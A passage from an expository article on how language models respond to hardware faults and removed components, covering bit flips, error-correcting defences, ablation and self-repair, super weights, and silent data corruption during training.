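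Most of the average loss seems to come from flips in the top exponent bit. With activation flips during prompt reading, Phi scored 62.8% on the yes-or-no questions when the flip hit that bit, and at least 80% for every other position. A random flip hits that bit one time in sixteen, which should lower the average from the clean score of 84.0% by (84.0 − 62.8)/16, or about 1.3 points. The measured loss for random positions was also 1.3 points. The match may be partly coincidence, because some of the other positions gave scores above the clean one.

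Flipping the top exponent bit can do much more harm in a weight. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) tested random flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B as a baseline for their work on deliberate ones. The model normally solved 78% of 50 mathematics problems. It solved only 6% after one random exponent flip of this kind, but still solved 70% after 27 random sign flips. Galil and colleagues describe random exponent flips as often highly destructive, so the 6% is an example, not an average. The loss is still much larger than the one Huang and colleagues measured. Part of the reason must be that a damaged weight stays damaged throughout a long chain of reasoning, whereas a model with a damaged activation can still guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

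Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. This design reduces the damage on average. In tests by Huang and colleagues, weight flips lowered the score on the science questions by 0.7 points for a mixture-of-experts version of Phi and by 1.4 points for the ordinary version, presumably because many flips landed in experts that the question didn't use. But the damage can still spread, as the exponent flip in Qwen shows.

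The flips described so far all changed the model's own numbers. A processor also handles memory addresses and other bookkeeping, so Chai and colleagues injected faults into individual GPU instructions. They ran each of six small models 4,000 times and counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if even one token differed from the fault-free output. On average, 21.7% of runs were abnormal with one fault and 85.6% with eight.

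Independent faults would produce almost the same increase, although it looks like a sudden collapse. If each fault has a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal run, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%. The faults therefore don't seem to make each other worse.

Most of the increase came from crashes. Integer instructions often calculate memory addresses, and an invalid address makes the processor stop with an error message. Floating-point instructions were more likely to cause silent errors, in which the run finished but gave a different output. Of 200 silent errors that Chai and colleagues traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and the rest from wrong addresses, as when a correct number was stored in the wrong place. In one case, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Fewer than 1% of flips in low-order bits caused a silent error, compared with 23.4% of flips in the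 top exponent bit in GPT-2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2.

### Why a few flips destroy a model

INT8 can't represent values like 10³⁸, but a model that uses it can still fail catastrophically. Liu and Chen tested this with OPT-125M, a small language model, by flipping each bit of its main weights with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 200,000 flips per trial. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. OPT-125M normally has a perplexity of about 25, which means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 25 equally likely tokens. Liu and Chen counted anything above 100 as a catastrophic failure.

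In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed near its normal range despite the 200,000 flips. In 26 trials it rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. Liu and Chen replayed flips from some of the failed trials and found that a single flip could reproduce the collapse. If a single flip caused each failure, about one random flip in four million is destructive.

The product *x* · Δ*W* explains why these flips are so rare. In INT8, Δ*W* has an upper limit, so a very large error also requires a very large activation. Most activations in the affected layer of OPT-125M lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but the activation at one position regularly reaches about 6. The same change to a weight therefore causes an error at least 30 times larger there than at most other positions. A flip destroys the model only if it hits a high-order bit in one of the few weights that multiply this outlier. The other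 flips cause small errors in many different directions, which largely cancel out when summed.

Larger models showed the same pattern. At the same error rate, Llama-2-7B failed in 0.1% of 1,000 trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.4%, although both had more than 15 million bit flips per trial. The two models are about the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference. A test of only a few trials would probably have missed failures this rare.

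### Fluent errors and gibberish

To study what damaged models write, Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. They ran ten trials per setting, using competition mathematics and programming tasks. They sorted the corrupted answers into four types: strings of malformed tokens, text that mixes languages, coherent text with faulty reasoning, and answers that stop too early.

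In mathematics, faulty reasoning was the main failure at the lowest error rates. At intermediate rates, some answers mixed languages or stopped early, and at high rates the models produced mostly gibberish. The change was abrupt in programming, where faulty reasoning was the main failure up to an error rate of 10⁻⁹ and every corrupted answer above that rate was gibberish.

The number of flips in top exponent bits may explain the error rate at which the output becomes gibberish. The expected number is the number of weights times the error rate. For a floating-point model with seven billion weights, it is 0.7 at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and 7 at 10⁻⁹, so the collapse comes at about the rate where at least one such flip becomes likely. Wen and colleagues instead attribute the abrupt change in programming to the strict syntax of code. Strict syntax would explain why damaged programs fail, but not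 why the text turns into malformed tokens.

The results at the lowest bit-flip rates need some caution because, at 10⁻¹², a model of this size would contain no flips in about nine trials out of ten. Small models also make many coherent mistakes in competition mathematics without any fault. Many of the wrong answers at that rate were therefore probably ordinary mistakes, and only a breakdown of the errors in clean runs could distinguish these from mistakes caused by flips.

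Wen and colleagues found that the output layer tolerated higher error rates than the attention and feed-forward layers. Chai and colleagues instead measured the harm per deviation, and found the output layer more sensitive. These results can both be correct, because a fixed error rate puts more flips into larger components, and the feed-forward layers hold over 60% of the weights in the mathematics models.

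A fluent wrong answer is usually worse for the operator than gibberish, because it fails silently. If a model that reads invoices produces malformed tokens, the program that expects an amount rejects them, and somebody reloads the weights. But the program accepts 1,480 in place of 1,840 because it has the right form, and the wrong payment goes out.

### Protecting the weights

Error-correcting memory stores check bits, each computed from a different subset of the data bits. If one bit flips, the pattern of mismatched check bits identifies which one, and the hardware restores its correct value. The standard code adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, or 12.5% more storage. It can also detect two flips in the same group, but it can't repair them.

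Huang and colleagues caution that not every GPU has error correction and that it may not cover all the memory on the chip. It also doesn't protect against an arithmetic unit calculating a wrong result, which is one reason engineers add checksums to the multiplications. Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in the same weight to simulate damage that error correction can't repair. Phi's average score over the 13 tasks was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two.

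Weights don't change while a model is serving users, so an operator who notices damage can easily repair it by reloading a clean copy. *LM-Fix* (2025) describes software that detects such damage by running the model on a fixed test input and comparing the result with a stored reference. The software detected up to 99% of single bit flips and added about 1 to 7.7% to the running time. It also stores enough redundant information to rebuild up to 50 damaged weights per layer without a full reload.

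Another option is to limit the range of activations. The operator records the largest values that each layer produces in clean runs, and the software then clips anything beyond them. This adds little more than one comparison per number, although the software has to handle NaN separately because ordinary comparisons with it return false. Clipping would reduce an activation of 10³⁷ to the limit, which is still a large value. But the limit has to leave room for the model's natural outliers, so many INT8 errors would fall within it. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Liu and Chen included range limits among the defences they tested, so the benefit for language models is uncertain.

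Huang and colleagues tested replacing float16 with INT8 in the most sensitive multiplications. With a fault during the first output token, Phi's score on the science questions rose from 81.8% to 83.0%. Without a fault, it fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. By these figures, the change improves average accuracy only if a fault occurs during that step in more than about 39% of requests, which is far more often than in any normal data centre. The change could still make sense for an operator who cares mainly about the worst cases.

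A repair method can also do more damage than the faults. Liu and Chen tested RADAR, an earlier defence that checks weights in groups of 512 and suppresses any group that fails the check. At the error rate they used, each group contained an average of 1.2 flipped bits, so RADAR suppressed much of the model. All four models collapsed in every trial, including Llama-2-7B, which had failed only once in 1,000 trials without protection. RADAR is suited to cases where flips are rare, and these trials provide little evidence about its usefulness there.

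Liu and Chen's own method, weight rotation, makes outliers less dangerous by spreading each one over many activations, so that a damaged weight no longer multiplies the full outlier. The software mixes the activations with one another before each multiplication. It has already applied the matching inverse to the weights, so the product stays the same apart from rounding. In the simplest case, the pair (*a*, 0) becomes (*a*/√2, *a*/√2). An outlier of 6 spread over 512 positions contributes only 6/√512, or about 0.27, to each.

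With rotation, none of the four models failed in 1,000 trials each. This is a clear improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times without rotation. The other three had failed only once or twice, so their failure counts are weak evidence that rotation helped. The drop in their worst perplexities is better evidence. Llama-2-7B's, for example, fell from 934 to 6.4. A rotation method that other researchers had designed for compressing models performed about equally well.

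In Liu and Chen's measurements on four models, rotation increased the time for reading a prompt by 5.2 to 14.1%, the time for each new token by 0.5 to 9.8%, and storage by less than 0.6%. The method protects only the weights in the main multiplications, not the normalisation steps or the scales. It would also do little for a BF16 model after a flip in the top exponent bit, because a weight of 10³⁸ overwhelms the calculation whether it is multiplied by an activation of 6 or 0.27.

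## Parts removed from a network, and how it compensates

A flipped bit usually leaves a part of the network working with a wrong number. Researchers have also studied what happens when a part contributes nothing. People expected networks to cope with this long before language models existed.

### The claim of the 1980s

David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues argued in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) that networks of simple units lose ability gradually as damage increases, and that losing any single unit does not make the whole network fail. Their two volumes became the standard work of connectionism, the school of cognitive science that modelled the mind as such a network rather than as a program that manipulates symbols.

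The claim rested partly on an analogy with the brain, whose abilities often decline gradually as neurons die, and partly on small simulated networks that the researchers deliberately damaged. The reason was distributed representation, in which the network stores each item as a pattern across many units and each connection helps to store many items. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 contributions of similar size and switches on when the total exceeds half its usual value. Cutting ten connections at random lowers the total by about 1%, so the unit still switches on, and it takes about 500 cuts to stop it.

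The argument holds only if the contributions are similar in size and the damage is random. If one connection supplied 60% of the total, cutting that connection alone would stop the unit. The argument does not show that training will keep the contributions similar.

### Removing a part and measuring the effect

Researchers use ablation to find out what a component does: they remove or replace its output in a trained network and compare the result with a run of the intact network. The component can be a single neuron, a whole layer or an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a block's attention part). The simplest method replaces the component's output with zeros. Later parts of the network may never have received zeros in training, so researchers often substitute the component's average output or its output on an unrelated text. Ablation is a form of fault injection,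 although few hardware faults would disable exactly one attention head.

A component's importance can mean two different things. Each component adds its output to the list of numbers that represents a token, so the score that the model finally gives to a possible next token is also a sum:

score = (*w*·*c*₁ + *w*·*c*₂ + … + *w*·*c*ₙ) / *S*

Here *c*₁ is what the first component added, *w* is the output layer's weights for that token, and *S* is the divisor from the last normalisation step. The first component's direct effect is its own term, *w*·*c*₁/*S*. Its total effect is the change in the score after it is ablated and all later components have recalculated their outputs from the altered list.

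A head's direct effect on the score often differs from the drop in score when the head is ablated. If the direct effect is 0.5 but ablation lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this difference self-repair.

### How much comes back

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer usually lowered the score of the model's favoured token by less than the layer's direct effect, although later components also depend on the missing output, which should make the drop larger. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a model with seven billion weights, 1,209 factual prompts, such as the name of a baseball player followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They then replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and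 measured the score of the token that the undamaged model had favoured.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18. The attention part of layer 20 then contributed more than in the clean run, while the other attention parts hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less once the ablated attention part stopped raising it. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

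Earlier researchers had found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so compensation in that model must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by itself, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they call this conjecture.

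The 70% is an average for one model on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families while the models processed ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. The other components partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens they made up for almost none of the loss, while on others the correct token's score was higher than it had been with the head intact.

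### Where the compensation comes from

Part of the compensation is arithmetic. A head that supports the correct token tends to push the list of numbers in the same direction as other components do, so removing it makes the numbers smaller overall and lowers *S*. The remaining terms are then divided by a smaller *S*. If the score is 15 and *S* falls by about 2%, the remaining terms grow by about 2%, which adds 0.3. This is enough to explain the example above, where removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, even if no later component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

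Some of the compensation also comes from later components that partly cancel earlier ones. Suppose an early component adds *x* to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, for a combined contribution of 0.3*x*. If the early component is removed, the later one stops subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active of them restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons responded to different prompts, which helps explain why the compensation is so uneven.

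Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain everything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one can: later components oppose the signal with a fixed strength, and they do so in the undamaged model too. They had four models with seven to nine billion weights judge whether statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half the verdict, and they varied the strength λ of that signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). For each later component they measured its contribution *E* to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

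*E*(λ) = *a* + γλ

In the example with *x*, *a* is 0 and γ is −0.7*x*. Setting λ to 0 raises the later component's contribution from −0.7*x* to 0. This looks like compensation, but the component has only stopped counteracting *x*. If a component switched on in response to damage, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

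This is good evidence for a fixed link in the components tested. But Ahmad and colleagues chose those components because their weights connect them to words about truth and falsehood, and the main experiments cover only one word of output. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two estimates may not conflict, since reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the list of numbers the way removing one does.

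Components often oppose each other in undamaged networks too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the list. In five of seven model families, each layer partly undid what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The pattern appeared only later in training. It can't be the general cause of compensation, because the researchers did not find it in GPT-2, where removing a head also changes the output by less than the head's direct effect.

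Further training can also change how much a network compensates. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the compensation for one attention head grew steadily as the model trained on a narrow task, until its behaviour shifted abruptly.

### Compensation in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger models compensated less for removed parts than smaller ones did, although larger models might be expected to have more spare parts. They compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary, and measured how much higher the models' final score was for Mary than for John.

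Removing ten heads damages some models more than others, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted each ablation until the heads' direct contribution to the lead fell by about 0.8. A negative number in the third column means the lead grew.

| Weights in the model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in Mary's lead | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
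| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

In a clean run, some heads in the smallest model lower Mary's lead by about 1.1, so the lead can recover a lot when they weaken. The same kind of head lowers it by only 0.2 in the largest model. Other attention heads also compensated for less of the remaining loss in the largest model, about 9% compared with 80% in the smallest. They were still responding, because the lead fell by another 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues held the most helpful ones at their normal output. Their responses may partly cancel one another, but nobody has tested this.

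Model size can't be the only factor in how well a network compensates. Chinchilla 7B compensated for about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size compensated for 32%, though on a different task and with different parts removed. The largest model didn't fail either. Its average lead in clean runs was about 4.3, so a fall of 0.58 would usually leave Mary well ahead. In this task, the size of the lead protects the answer more than the compensation does.

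### Super weights

Some parts have no effective substitute. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. Perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. They set between one and six weights to zero and measured perplexity and accuracy on four-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25%:

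| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B still answered most questions correctly because the test only compares the perplexity of four given answers. A model can rank the answers fairly well even when it can no longer write a sentence, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed much of the damage.

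Super weights produce extremely large activations. They lie mostly in the multiplication that compresses the feed-forward part's output, where Huang and colleagues also found models most sensitive to bit flips. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that caused the largest activations in all 1,000 sample texts, so the damage isn't confined to particular topics. Later components can offset a missing contribution to one score while their own inputs remain roughly normal, but removing a super weight probably disturbs the inputs of many later components at once, which may be why compensation fails here.

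Subramanian and colleagues also removed the two largest weights in the relevant layers of five other models. They saw practically no effect and concluded that super weights are not universal. The test doesn't establish that, because it selected weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had located super weights by tracing large activations. Size is a poor guide. In Subramanian and colleagues' own data, the largest weights in the Qwen model exceed those in OLMo-1B, yet removing them did nothing. Tracing activations in the same five models would be a fairer test.

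### How far the claim of gradual loss holds

The connectionists were largely right about typical damage. Cui and Wang (2024) found in *Cherry on Top* that the great majority of weights have minimal influence, across model families and sizes. Models can also lose sizeable parts without collapsing immediately. *PIP* (2025) describes a method that shrinks models by deleting the layers it rates as least critical. OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, had a perplexity of 16.9 when complete, 20.4 after losing 12.5% of its layers, 38.7 after losing 20.8% and 98.9 after losing 29.2%. Perplexity rises faster as more layers are removed, but these figures show no sudden collapse. Random deletion would presumably do more harm, since the method spares the important layers.

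The claim isn't guaranteed to hold, because training doesn't keep the contributions similar. If a fault deleted a random 1% of Mistral-7B's weights, it would have a 1% chance of deleting the one critical weight, which would make the model collapse. In most other cases the loss would probably be modest. The average over many trials would look like graceful degradation, as it did for system B, which scored 80 in most trials and 0 in a few.

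Most of these experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use. Outsiders can't remove parts of a commercial model whose weights they don't have. The Pythia results suggest that a large model may not tolerate the same damage as a small one from the same family.

### Compensation without a diagnosis

Engineers use "repair" for a process that detects a fault, locates it and restores or replaces the broken part, as when software restarts a crashed agent. In an ablated network, no component detects that another has failed, nothing restores the missing part, and no log records the loss. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the later components don't even change how they work. Rushing and Nanda themselves warn that the compensation may be a by-product of other mechanisms.

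Compensation also tends to restore whatever the network computed before the removal, whether or not it was correct. Rushing and Nanda expect that if a head lowers the score of the correct token, the remaining components will partly cancel the benefit of removing that head.

This compensation hides the fault from an operator and gives no warning. The smallest Pythia model gave Mary a slightly larger lead after the ablation than before, so checking its output would not have revealed the fault. When Gupta and colleagues then held the compensating heads' output fixed, the lead fell by 0.73, nearly all of the original loss.

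## Faults during training

An operator can repair a finished network by reloading a clean copy of its weights. During training, no clean copy of the final weights exists yet, and a wrong number can become part of what the network learns.

### How thousands of chips train one model

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of text, and the program computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted each next token. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.) In the backward pass, the program works back from the output to the first layer, computing the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. The optimiser, the part of the program that changes the weights, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

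To train faster, engineers copy the network onto many groups of chips, and each group processes different text. Before every update, the groups average their gradients and each apply the average, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until every other group has delivered its gradient.

### When a machine crashes

A crashed machine stops the whole run, so the fault is easy to notice. This is a collapse by the definition used here, since one failed chip idles thousands of healthy ones, but it is usually short. The operators replace the machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state. They lose the steps since that checkpoint and the time the restart takes.

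Frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work, but saving them also takes time. If each save takes δ, the interval between saves is *T* and the average time between crashes is *M*, the share of time lost is about

δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

because the average crash comes halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when *T* = √(2δ*M*), which engineers call the Young–Daly formula.

Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures per GPU-hour, according to *Checkmate* (2025). With 16,384 GPUs, that is about one failure every three hours. If each save stopped training for a minute, the best interval between saves would be 19 minutes, and the run would lose about 5% of its time to saving and another 5% to repeated work. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), failures came 56 hours apart on average, so with one-minute saves the best interval would be 82 minutes, and a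 run would lose about 2.4% of its time in total. The cluster's operators saved every 2.2 hours in one stage of training. The 23 interrupted runs they examined lost 0.98 hours each on average, close to the half-interval that the formula assumes.

The formula leaves out restart time, which also increases with cluster size. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs took up to 1,000 seconds.

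### How often chips return wrong numbers

A chip with silent data corruption doesn't stop a training run. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that such an event affected its training every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of the Llama 3 run to silent data corruption (Ma, Pei and colleagues, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025). These were 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026).

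The newest figures come from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training. A run on 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days at that rate, which is close to Google's estimate, although Google used different chips. Only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. Meta counted only events that interrupted the run, so it probably missed many others.

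All 18 incidents recurred on the same GPUs, so the cause was lasting defects rather than stray particles. The errors were intermittent. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and the loss differed from normal in only one run. Testing chips before a run therefore isn't enough, and healthy chips can develop defects later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance, reports that 25% of the defects studied appeared in tests before deployment and 40% appeared around a year after deployment.

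### One wrong value, step by step

Suppose a chip computes an activation as 1,000 instead of 1 during the forward pass. Later layers may shrink or spread this error, as they do in a finished model. The program discards the activation after the step, so the error can last only by changing the weights through the gradient.

The gradient for a weight is the product of the activation it multiplies and a signal passed back from later layers. If the activation is 1,000 times too large, so is the gradient for every weight that multiplies it. If the signal is wrong, the gradient is wrong too, and the error travels back to all earlier layers.

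Next, the groups average their gradients. Suppose 1,000 groups should each produce a gradient of 0.01 for some weight, but one produces 10. The average is then about 0.02. Averaging has made the error 1,000 times smaller, but all 1,000 copies of the network now apply the same wrong gradient. Because the copies remain identical, comparing their weights afterwards won't reveal the error. If the faulty gradient is 10³⁰, the average is still about 10²⁷, and if it is NaN, the average is also NaN.

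Most training programs then clip the gradient. If its overall length exceeds a limit, they scale every entry down by the same factor. This prevents an enormous step, but it also shrinks the correct entries, so the network learns little from that batch. Altenbernd and Wiesner noticed that if the length overflows to infinity, the scaling factor becomes zero. The program then discards what every chip computed for that step, and the optimiser moves the weights using only stored information about earlier gradients.

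That memory consists of two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square. With the settings that Altenbernd and Wiesner used, and leaving out minor terms, the optimiser computes

*m* = 0.9 × old *m* + 0.1 × *g*

*v* = 0.999 × old *v* + 0.001 × *g*²

change in the weight = η × *m*/√*v*

where η sets the size of a normal step. If *g* has been 0.01 for a long time, *m* and √*v* are both 0.01, and the weight changes by η per step. Now let one gradient be 1, or 100 times too large. *m* rises to 0.109 and √*v* to 0.033, so the weight changes by only 3.3η. But *v* returns to normal much more slowly than *m*. Fifty steps later, *m* has almost recovered while √*v* is still 0.032, so the weight learns at about a third of its normal speed. It takes about 2,300 steps for *v* to fall to twice its normal value.

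Without clipping, *v* can become infinite, and the weight then never changes again. In one of Altenbernd and Wiesner's runs without clipping, a single corrupted gradient stalled training entirely.

### NaN, spikes and drift

NaN is the easiest sign of corruption to detect. Training software commonly skips the update when the loss is NaN, so an occasional NaN does little harm. If NaNs are frequent, the software skips so many updates that the network stops learning.

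A spike, in which the loss jumps and then returns to normal, is harder to interpret because unstable training can also produce spikes. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers restarted a run ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and spiked again in four later runs, but at different steps. A software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed a defective GPU.

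A fault can make the weights drift away from those of a clean run while the loss looks normal, so drift can be detected only by comparing the two runs. Ma and colleagues made this comparison with 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent data corruption. They trained the same model on a faulty and a healthy machine at the same time. Healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from the fault.

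To measure the errors before they built up, Ma and colleagues replaced the faulty machine's results with correct ones after every attention and feed-forward calculation. Three machines made no errors under these conditions. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the numbers from the attention part's forward pass were wrong. In another test they corrected only the weights after each step, and the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length.

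Without correction, the loss on all 15 machines stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily apart. The weights on most machines drifted at similar rates, although some machines made errors millions of times more often than others. It seems that an error only has to change the course of training slightly, and ordinary training then widens the gap.

Drift alone is therefore weak evidence of harm. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on several sets of questions. On one set, changing the order of the training data changed 6.7% of the model's answers, and the faults on most machines changed no more than that. But on one machine the loss spiked near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. Spikes on other machines came earlier, and those models recovered.

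These experiments used one machine per model, so no healthy machines diluted the errors. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) instead simulated one defective GPU among 16. They trained two small GPT-2 models from scratch, 7,664 times in total, using error patterns from a detailed simulation of the chip. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value.

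A few runs again ended much worse than the typical run. In one 16-bit format, with a fault at every step, median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs ended above 192. Some models with nearly normal perplexity also did measurably worse on two language tests.

Tyagi and colleagues found that faults did more damage if they began early in training, and they think the network is more sensitive then. But their simulated faults stayed active until training ended, so an early fault also corrupted more steps. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a fault's timing from the effect of its duration.

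### Why the largest error need not do the most lasting harm

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the largest jump in loss after a fault with the difference that remained at the end of the run. They used two models with about 130 million weights and corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one component at a time, in 1% of the training steps.

In the forward pass, errors in the feed-forward layers and in the attention values (the information attention gathers from earlier tokens) caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which attention uses to compute each token's score, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end.

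Because attention weights always sum to 1, even badly wrong scores produce an output of ordinary size, though it mixes the wrong tokens. An error in the values or the feed-forward part can produce enormous numbers, which normalisation and clipping reduce. A moderate error passes these limits at nearly full strength, and the optimiser applies the resulting faulty gradient. This explanation fits the results, but the runs lasted only about 800 to 950 steps, too few to show whether the difference would persist through a full training run.

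Errors in the backward pass did similar damage almost wherever they occurred. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that nearly all the faults that raised the final loss were in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the finished gradient of a layer's weights were an exception and did little harm. They attribute this to the averaging across GPUs, which they argue does not reduce errors in activations and in the backward signal because those errors act before it. But the gradients computed from those wrong numbers are averaged too. A better explanation may be that an error in one layer's weight gradient affects only that layer, while an error in the backward signal corrupts the gradients of all earlier layers.

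### Repeating the work

If a program notices a suspicious update immediately, it can discard the update and repeat the step. Altenbernd and Wiesner tested this by training three sizes of model for 10,000 steps on a single GPU. They injected a fault about once every 100 steps, far more often than in practice, and each fault lasted one to five steps. In some runs, the program repeated a step whenever the size of the weight changes jumped. The table shows the final loss:

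| Weights in the model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps, although the increases look small. Repeating the affected steps undid the setback completely, and the monitoring slowed training by only about 1%.

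However, Altenbernd and Wiesner switched off the faults during the repeats, whereas a defective GPU might make the same mistake again. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the calculations that had gone wrong, some GPUs got them wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. If a GPU always gets a calculation wrong, a different chip has to repeat it.

Xia and colleagues combined several defences. Their program always computes the queries and keys twice, checks for abnormal activations elsewhere, and repeats the step if either check fails. It also multiplies the gradients by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and divides them by the same factor before the update. This leaves the update unchanged, but a flipped exponent bit is more likely to shrink the enlarged gradients than to enlarge them further. In tests on models with about 1 billion and 0.6 billion weights, small faults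 raised the final loss by 0.017 and 0.023 respectively without these defences. The defences removed nearly all of this increase and added 1.7% and 6.8% to the training time.

For the larger model, multiplying the gradients alone cut the increase from 0.017 to 0.0003, while checking only the queries and keys left it at 0.017. Errors in the backward pass therefore seem to have caused most of the increase in this test, even though query and key errors are the most persistent in the forward pass.

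Repeating one step doesn't fix an error that has gone unnoticed for days. The operators have to return to a checkpoint from before the error, and they may not know which checkpoints are clean. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault visible in the loss only once in 10,000 steps can contaminate ten or more checkpoints. Finding the responsible GPU by rerunning the job could take nearly three times as much computing as the full training run.

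### A reversed reward

Repeating a calculation doesn't help if the program itself is wrong, because every healthy chip will give the same wrong result. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described such a fault in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. The program changed the model's weights so as to increase a reward:

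*R* = *r* − β*D*

Here *r* is the predicted human rating of the text, and *D* measures how far the model has moved from the original GPT-2. The penalty β*D* keeps the text natural.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals apparently cancelled each other in the penalty term, so the program maximised −*r* − β*D*, which favours fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Reversing only the sign of *R* would have made the program maximise −*r* + β*D*, which favours unnatural text, and somebody would soon have noticed the gibberish.

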